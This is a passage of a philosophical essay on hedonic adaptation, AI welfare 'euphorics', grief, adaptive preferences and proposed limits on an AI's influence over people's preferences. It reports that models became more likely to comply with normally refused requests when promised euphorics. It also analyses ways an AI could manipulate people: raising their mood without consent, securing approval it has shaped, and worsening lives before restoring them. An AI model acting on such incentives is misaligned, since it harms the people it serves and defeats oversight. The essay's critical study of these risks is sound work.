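The image euphorics made models write more cheerfully without lowering their scores on standard ability tests, which sounds like Pearce's high-functioning bliss. Other results were less reassuring, and ability tests alone would have missed them. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, describes an experiment in which models chose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric. They came to choose it most of the time. In contrived comparisons, models also preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life, and the Center for AI Safety's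 *ML Safety Newsletter 20* reports that they preferred a description of something like a cozy afternoon to curing cancer. The newsletter warns against blindly maximizing what AIs prefer.

It is less clear that the euphorics benefited the models. The models' choices are unsurprising because the researchers optimized each input to be chosen. The better evidence is that the inputs also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness, which the researchers did not use in the optimization.

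In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines this study and two others and concludes that they don't establish even functional pleasure and pain. Ren and colleagues pasted two transcripts into a model's memory as though it had taken part in both conversations, then asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The question presupposes that the model can be happy, and may prompt it to play a character who is. Across 42 models, the answers correlated only moderately with the models' separate happiness ratings (0.47 on average).

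The researchers had also given models a way to end conversations, and models more often ended those they rated as unpleasant. Williams replies that the models may have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both why they ended these conversations and why they rated them low. People also change unpleasant feelings without changing the cause, as when they take a painkiller for a headache. None of the three studies tested whether models try to change their own states in this way.

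It is also unclear whose feelings the measurements describe. In another study, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents emotions in much the same way whether they are its own, the user's or a fictional character's. An actor playing a man in pain also has to keep track of that pain, but doesn't have to feel it. Williams thinks the question is still open, and lists effects of mood that nobody has looked for in these models. For example, people and animals in a bad mood tend to interpret ambiguous signals pessimistically. Researchers could test whether a model that has just seen a euphoric interprets an ambiguous email more optimistically.

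Even perfect evidence about function might not settle whether the model gains anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), an earlier philosophical paper with the same title as Ren's, explains that this depends on what pleasure is. Language agents probably have no pleasure if it requires a particular felt quality, but they might have some if it is a certain attitude toward an experience, as many philosophers of wellbeing believe.

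*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that such states matter for safety whether or not anyone feels them. For example, Gioino reports that models in Ren's study became more likely to comply with requests they would normally refuse when the researchers promised them more euphorics.

### Whoever controls the supply

A person whose happiness depended on a drug or an implant could be bribed in the same way, or threatened. If someone switched off Nora's treatment, she would fall from +20 to 0, a normal mood for her untreated neighbors. That drop would be more than twice as large as the one she feels today when a friend dies.

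Pearce answers that dependence is a problem only if the thing people depend on is harmful or the supply might fail. He points out that everyone already depends on food and nobody calls that addiction. But food comes from millions of farms, whereas an implant may come from one company. When Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, went out of business in 2019, hundreds of people were left with a device in their heads that nobody maintained.

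Pearce's best reply is to use genes, because no company can withdraw them. Their permanence also makes mistakes hard to correct. Pearce writes that there would be no going back, and counts "a lifetime's freedom from second thoughts" among the benefits. But if engineers had set someone's dips too shallow, that person would need second thoughts to complain about it.

An AI that adjusted people's moods from day to day could correct such mistakes, but it would create the greatest dependence. It would control the supply and also influence how people felt about its use of that control. Nora could keep a switch, out of the AI's reach, that returned her to her old baseline, but the switch would protect her only if she was willing to use it while she felt wonderful.

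## Whether fading happiness is a mistake, and who may change it

A man who has just been cured of cancer has good reason to be overjoyed. Five years later he is still cured, but he hardly thinks about it. His reason for joy has not changed, so it seems that either his joy was excessive or his indifference is a mistake. If the indifference is the mistake, an AI that stopped happiness from fading would make people's feelings more accurate as well as more pleasant.

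Gregory (2026) argues in *Take in Your Hen* that neither feeling need be a mistake. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object merits it. It is fitting to fear that a cancer has spread, but not to fear a house spider. An emotion's usefulness is a separate matter, since laughing at the boss's joke may help an employee's career even if the joke isn't funny. Gregory therefore sets aside the benefits and harms of hedonic adaptation and asks only whether it makes people misjudge their lives.

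The title comes from a children's story by Julia Donaldson, in which an old woman complains that her house is too small. A wise old man tells her to take in her hen, then her goat, her pig and her cow, and finally to put them all out. The house now seems enormous to her, although its size hasn't changed.

### Why the scale should move

Gregory starts from the idea that people should be happy to the extent that their circumstances are good. But happiness has an upper limit and goodness does not, since any life could be longer and any world could contain more flourishing creatures. If happiness had to be proportional to how good people's circumstances are compared with the best possible ones, no finite amount of good would merit even 1 percent of the maximum happiness, and nobody should ever be happy. Gregory finds this implausible, because someone who loses their home and family and gets both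 back overnight should surely be happier afterward.

A curve that levels off avoids this result. One that matches Gregory's numbers is

happiness = 100 × (1 − e^(−g/L))

where *g* is how good a person's circumstances are and *L* sets how soon the curve levels off. Happiness reaches 98 percent of its maximum when *g* is four times *L*. In Gregory's illustration, the life of a 14th-century laborer is worth about 2 units, and a modern reader's realistic prospects lie between 5 and 10.

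| Where happiness reaches 98 percent | Laborer (2 units) | Modern life going badly (5) | Modern life going well (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 units | 55% | 86% | 98% |
| 20 units | 33% | 63% | 86% |
| 1,000 units | 0.8% | 2% | 4% |

If the curve levels off at 2 units, modern people should be ecstatic whatever happens in their love lives, while if it levels off at 1,000, nobody alive should be more than slightly happy. Gregory concludes that the curve should shift with a person's circumstances. Suppose that clean drinking water makes someone's circumstances good to degree 4. That person should be 80 percent happy when the water first arrives and perhaps 55 percent happy once it is commonplace, because *L* in the formula has risen from 2.5 to 5. Both feelings are fitting, even though the water is as good as ever.

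### How much this proves

The third row of the table is a problem for Gregory because a single fixed curve there puts the laborer at 33 percent and the luckiest modern person at 86, which leaves plenty of room to feel the difference between a good life and a bad one. Gregory would reply that this curve suits these lives only by luck, and that people in a much better world would all be near the maximum. That is true, but it shows only that the scale should move between very different worlds, not that delight in a new job should fade within a year.

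Gregory has a separate argument for faster fading. A newlywed who stayed near the top of their happiness range could not respond properly to the next piece of good news. How much this matters depends on how much of the range a marriage uses up. On the third row's curve, someone whose circumstances improved from 6 to 8 would go from 70 percent to 80 percent and could still become happier. Gregory also thinks that happiness can fade too fast, because joy that lasted an instant would hardly count as a response. The right speed remains an open question, so an AI that made the happiness from gains take twice as long to fade would not necessarily make anyone's happiness unfitting.

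Gregory also leaves open what should move the scale. Perhaps people should be happy only about new goods, or about goods that were recently improbable, or about things going better than they easily could have. The choice matters for the man who recovered from cancer. His cure stopped being new long ago, but if he could easily have relapsed this year, he should still be happy about it on the last view.

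If recent experience sets the scale, an AI could make the old woman's delight fitting by first filling her house with animals and then removing them. Gregory doesn't insist that her delight is fitting, only that fading alone doesn't make it unfitting. Still, an AI rewarded for fitting happiness would have an incentive to make people's lives worse before restoring them.

Like the evolutionary argument from limited range, this argument weakens if engineers can widen the range of happiness. If they raised the maximum a hundredfold, the last row would become workable, since 2 percent of the new maximum would be twice the greatest happiness anyone can feel now. Gregory anticipates the objection that the limit is only a fact about present human psychology, and replies that people need to know how happy to be given the limits they have. This is a good answer for people today, but it gives them no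 reason to keep those limits.

Pearce's raised baseline fares worse than fading happiness by Gregory's standard that people should be unhappy when their circumstances are bad. With a raised baseline, Nora would still feel wonderful on the day her friend dies, even though her mood would dip and might prompt her to call the friend's family.

### Grief that ends too soon

Gregory applies the same reasoning to bad events. Someone who develops arthritis should be sad for a time and then less sad, so that they can respond to worse news later. This is harder to accept when the bad event is a death.

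*Love and Death* (Moller, 2007) begins with research on how people react when a spouse dies. In one study, nearly half of the bereaved did not have even mild depression. In another, they had more symptoms than a comparison group only at two months after the death. About one person in ten became much happier. The German panel suggests that life satisfaction takes longer to recover, but Moller's argument requires only that some people recover quickly.

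Recovering quickly from a partner's death looks like good news. If the best reaction to a loss is whatever serves the survivor's interests, little or no grief would be best. Moller rejects the cynical reply that people who recover quickly never loved their partners, because these people had made sacrifices for their partners and suffered over their partners' smallest misfortunes. Academics also recover quickly from being denied tenure, and nobody doubts that they wanted it.

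Moller's own worries are about importance and insight. A baseball player is important to his team if it struggles without him. Likewise, if a man would be back to normal a few months after his wife's death, she matters less to him than she supposes, even while she is alive. Emotions give insight because, like the senses, they help people perceive what things are worth. A widower who has stopped grieving still knows that his wife is dead, but he no longer takes in how much he has lost.

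To test these worries, Moller imagines the Super-resilient, who would make great sacrifices for their spouses but shrug when their spouses die and check what is on television. Most readers find the Super-resilient disturbing, so those readers must care about something besides avoiding distress. Moller also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a loss as deeply after fifty years as after half an hour and can never remarry. He concedes that ordinary people may have roughly the best level of resilience overall, and claims only that they have reason to regret it.

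Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, thinks that blindness to the past is the lesser problem, and that people are dismayed by the prospect that they will stop caring about someone they now love. If Smuts is right, an AI could not solve the problem by reminding a widower how good his marriage had been. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, asks how grief can rightly diminish when the reason for it, the death, is as real after ten years as after one.

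Gregory and Moller disagree less than they seem to. A mind with a limited range of feeling cannot keep grieving fully for one person and also respond fully to everything that happens afterward. Gregory allows that feeling in exact proportion to value might still be an ideal, which people fall short of because of their limits. If so, it makes sense for them to regret falling short even though they did nothing wrong, just as someone might regret missing one of two funerals held on the same day.

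Moller's argument bears on speeding recovery from losses, a policy that looked harmless in the earlier sums. An AI might offer a widower a treatment that shortened his grief to a week. If he would otherwise have recovered as quickly as the German widowers, the treatment would spare him a little over one point-year. His wife might have hated the idea, but a system that counts only future experiences would give her wishes no weight, because she will have no more experiences.

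### Contentment with too little

People also get used to conditions that nobody should have to accept. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If we judge a society by whether people have what they want, it would count as improving if it denied them something until they stopped wanting it.

Amartya Sen applied this idea to poverty. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but almost none of the widows did. The widows had probably learned to expect little for themselves, since it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. According to Klausen and colleagues, Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum treat such adaptation as a form of self-abnegation.

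Just over half of the Latin American slum families that received no house were satisfied with their quality of life. An AI that judged need by satisfaction alone would help a dissatisfied lawyer before it helped those satisfied families.

This argument is convincing as a point about evidence. A contented answer doesn't show that someone's conditions are acceptable. That is a reason to inspect roofs and test blood as well as ask questions, but it doesn't justify keeping poor people distressed. If an AI abolished adaptation, families would mind each leak as much as they did the first. Officials might find it harder to ignore how neglected these families are, but the families would be more miserable.

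It is harder to settle whether such contentment is also worth less. Klausen and colleagues think adaptation can be good or bad depending on how it comes about. Someone who goes deaf and learns sign language has gained a skill, whereas a girl whose parents keep her out of school, and who eventually stops wanting to read, has lost an ambition. Both may rate their lives an 8, so an AI that saw only the ratings could not tell that the girl needed a teacher.

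### What each theory of wellbeing implies

Whether accurate feelings matter for their own sake depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* divides theories of wellbeing in the standard way, into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for anyone and that only its pleasantness makes it good. On this view, hedonic adaptation can be valuable only for its effects.

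Those effects would have to be large. On the earlier figures, keeping a 2-point gain fresh for twenty years adds about 37 point-years. Suppose fading happiness might help a woman notice that her marriage is failing, and that she would lose 50 point-years if she didn't notice. Stopping the fading would have to raise her risk of missing the problem by 74 percentage points (37 divided by 50) before a hedonist should object. If she might instead miss the signs of a fatal illness and lose forty years at 5 points above neutral, the loss would be 200 point-years, and a rise of about 19 percentage points would be enough. These losses are invented, but they show why a hedonist can't defend fading just because it is sometimes useful.

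On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A woman who wants her husband to love her is worse off if he doesn't, whether or not she ever finds out. Accurate feelings matter directly only for people who want them, but many do. Few would choose to stay delighted with a marriage after it had become a sham. An objective-list theory holds that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list could include responding to events as they deserve, in which case Moller's widower loses something even if he never misses it. But pleasure is usually on the list too, so a small gain in accuracy would not justify a large amount of grief.

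### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, is the best-known test of whether anything besides experience matters. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* describes a device that stimulates the brain to give people experiences, such as writing a great novel or falling in love, that they cannot tell from real life. A hedonist has to accept that a life in the machine is as good for a person as a real one with the same pleasures. Most philosophers thought this plainly false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics manuals routinely treated the thought experiment as a refutation of hedonism until experiments in the 2010s cast doubt on it.

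In one of those experiments, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. About half said they would stay. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave. People may therefore be reluctant to enter the machine partly because they prefer whatever life they already have.

Hedonists have other replies. Silverstein argues that people came to want contact with reality because it usually makes them happy, so this desire doesn't show that anything besides happiness is good for them. Richard Kraut, whose view Theunissen discusses, accepts that whether a person's friends really care makes no difference to the quality of that person's life if the experience is the same, which many find hard to believe. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the machine is a problem only for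 hedonists. Desire theories seem to have trouble with it too, since they imply that life in the machine would go perfectly for someone who wants nothing except to be there.

The experience machine is only partly relevant to hedonic adaptation. A woman who is still delighted with her house after ten years is not deceived, because the house is real and as good as it ever was. She would be like someone in the machine only if she stayed delighted after the house became damp and unsafe. On a theory that values contact with reality, a feeling should depend on its object, and a lasting feeling can still do that.

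De Brigard's reversal also works for adaptation. Imagine that parents had always felt as much joy in their children as on the day the children were born, and that an AI offered to make this joy fade within two years so that they could judge other good news more precisely. Hardly anyone would accept. This suggests that people are attached to fading partly because it is familiar. However, the imagined parents would also be attached to what they were used to, so their refusal doesn't show that lasting joy is better.

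### Happiness as a target for policy

A government or an AI company might hope to avoid these disputes by measuring happiness and raising it. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) argues against economists who proposed something similar. He thinks happiness is too ambiguous, and the objections to equating it with welfare too serious, for it to replace preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare. One of his targets is Daniel Kahneman's "objective happiness", the sum of a person's momentary pleasures, which is close to what a wellbeing maximizer would maximize.

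Preferences have well-known faults too, since people often want things that are bad for them. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out Hausman's answer that satisfying people's preferences can be evidence that they are well off, even though it need not be what makes them well off. He holds that this is so whichever theory of wellbeing is true. Similarly, a doctor treats temperature as evidence of health without thinking that health consists of being 37 degrees. Sarch replies that nobody has yet shown that people's preferences are reliable enough to use as evidence in this way.

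Hedonists can make the same reply more forcefully. If people evolved to misjudge what will make them happy, their choices are poor evidence of what does. For example, some users of warm chatbots wanted them more while liking them less. Hedonists can also say that the ambiguity of "happiness" is a reason to measure more carefully and doesn't affect whether pleasure is good. Hausman's caution still suits a powerful AI better than the hedonists' does. A person who chooses badly can choose again, but if an AI alters someone's feelings based on a bad measure, that person may no longer want the mistake corrected.

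### Choosing a change and having it imposed

Nora might ask a doctor to raise her baseline, or an AI might raise it without telling her, and her mood could end up the same either way. To a strict hedonist, the difference matters only for its consequences, such as fear of the AI. Everyone else has a more direct reason to object to the second case, because the AI decided for her what she would feel.

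Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call for AI systems that help people flourish as well as avoid harm. They distinguish consented guidance, in which people authorize a system to help them pursue their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals. They compare a good AI to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients benefit from expert judgment but keep the final choice. They warn that training a system to maximize a single stand-in for wellbeing, such as happiness, may distort the lives it is meant to improve, since good lives can include struggle and even suffering.

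Many cases fall between a request and an imposition. A company might turn on a mood-lifting feature by default and let users turn it off. Under Pearce's proposal, parents would choose a baseline mood for a child who cannot be asked. Someone might install an app to feel less stressed and find that it has also shortened their grief for a brother. Agreeing to a general goal doesn't mean agreeing to every way of reaching it, so a person would need to consent to the particular change in feeling.

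### Why approval afterward proves little

An AI might raise people's baseline happiness first and ask them later whether they are glad. Nearly all of them would probably say yes, but the treatment they are judging would also have changed how they judge things.

Suppose that observers think the change is as likely to be bad for Nora as good. If it was good for her, there is a 95 percent chance that she will approve afterward. If it was bad, there is still a 90 percent chance, because she is now content with almost everything. Her approval raises the probability that the change was good only slightly:

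0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent

If she complained, the probability would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33 percent. A complaint from someone made content is therefore much more informative than praise. If the treatment had not affected her judgment, so that she would approve of a bad change only 20 percent of the time, her approval would have raised the probability to 83 percent.

Getting Nora's consent beforehand avoids this problem, but she has never felt anything like +20, and people often mispredict how changes will make them feel. A trial would help her decide. She could live at the higher baseline for three months, return to the old one, and choose after the letdown had passed, since in the first days she might beg to go back just to end the letdown. Her friends could also report whether she had noticed when they were in trouble. This evidence would not be conclusive, but unlike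 her contentment at +20, it could count against the treatment.

### Limits on an AI's influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn such concerns into mathematical constraints. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should limit that influence instead of assuming that preferences are fixed. Their model tracks the state of the world, a person's beliefs, and the person's preferences in several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values. The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing subject to five limits:

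- It must not create lasting conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a commitment.
- The person must endorse the outcome at the end.
- It may shift the person's preferences only so far.
- It must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The second limit has the same problem as Nora's approval, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences the person has at the end, which the AI may have shaped. They also describe a stricter standard from Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI's plan must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. The AI could then change Nora's baseline only if both the present Nora and the altered one accepted the change. Kanwal and Tran object that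 an AI following this standard would often do nothing. The standard would also block treatment for an addict who resists at first and is grateful later.

The limit on influence compares the person's preferences with those they would have had under some reference policy, such as minimal intervention. If D(t) is the distance between the two in week *t*, the AI must keep

D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T) ≤ B

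where B is an influence budget. Because the distance counts again every week, lasting changes are expensive. A shift of 1 unit that persists for a year uses up 52 units of the budget. One that halves every four weeks uses only about 6.3, so a budget of 10 would allow the second and forbid the first. An AI under this limit would have a reason to prefer changes that wear off.

Kanwal and Tran also cap D(t) in each period to limit the speed of change. But the cap limits only the size of the shift, so an AI could make the full shift allowed in the first week. To limit the speed, they would need to cap how much D changes from one week to the next.

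A more serious gap for hedonic adaptation is that D measures preferences, not feelings. An AI that made Nora twenty points happier without changing what she wanted might use none of its budget, and its aim of improving her wellbeing would give it a strong reason to try. The budget would also have to cover changes to her baseline happiness and to how strongly she reacts to events. The limits on false beliefs and lost options would be more useful here as they stand. If lasting delight led Nora to believe that a failing marriage was sound, the AI would violate the fourth limit, and the fifth favors changes she can reverse.

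These limits are a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget and the choice of reference policy to others. The choice of reference can affect whether an AI may keep helping someone. If the reference for the girl whose parents keep her out of school is no intervention, an AI that revived her wish to read would be using up its budget and might have to stop. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention reference is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, but somebody still has to decide which preferences reflect harm. For education, they suggest that the reference could be a human tutor.

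Laukkonen and colleagues would spread such decisions among many communities and institutions, so that no single company or government sets one idea of the good life for everyone. This would protect people from a distant laboratory with unusual views about happiness, but it would do less for the girl, whose own community may have taught her not to want school. She would need to know about, and be able to use, an AI that her parents had not chosen.
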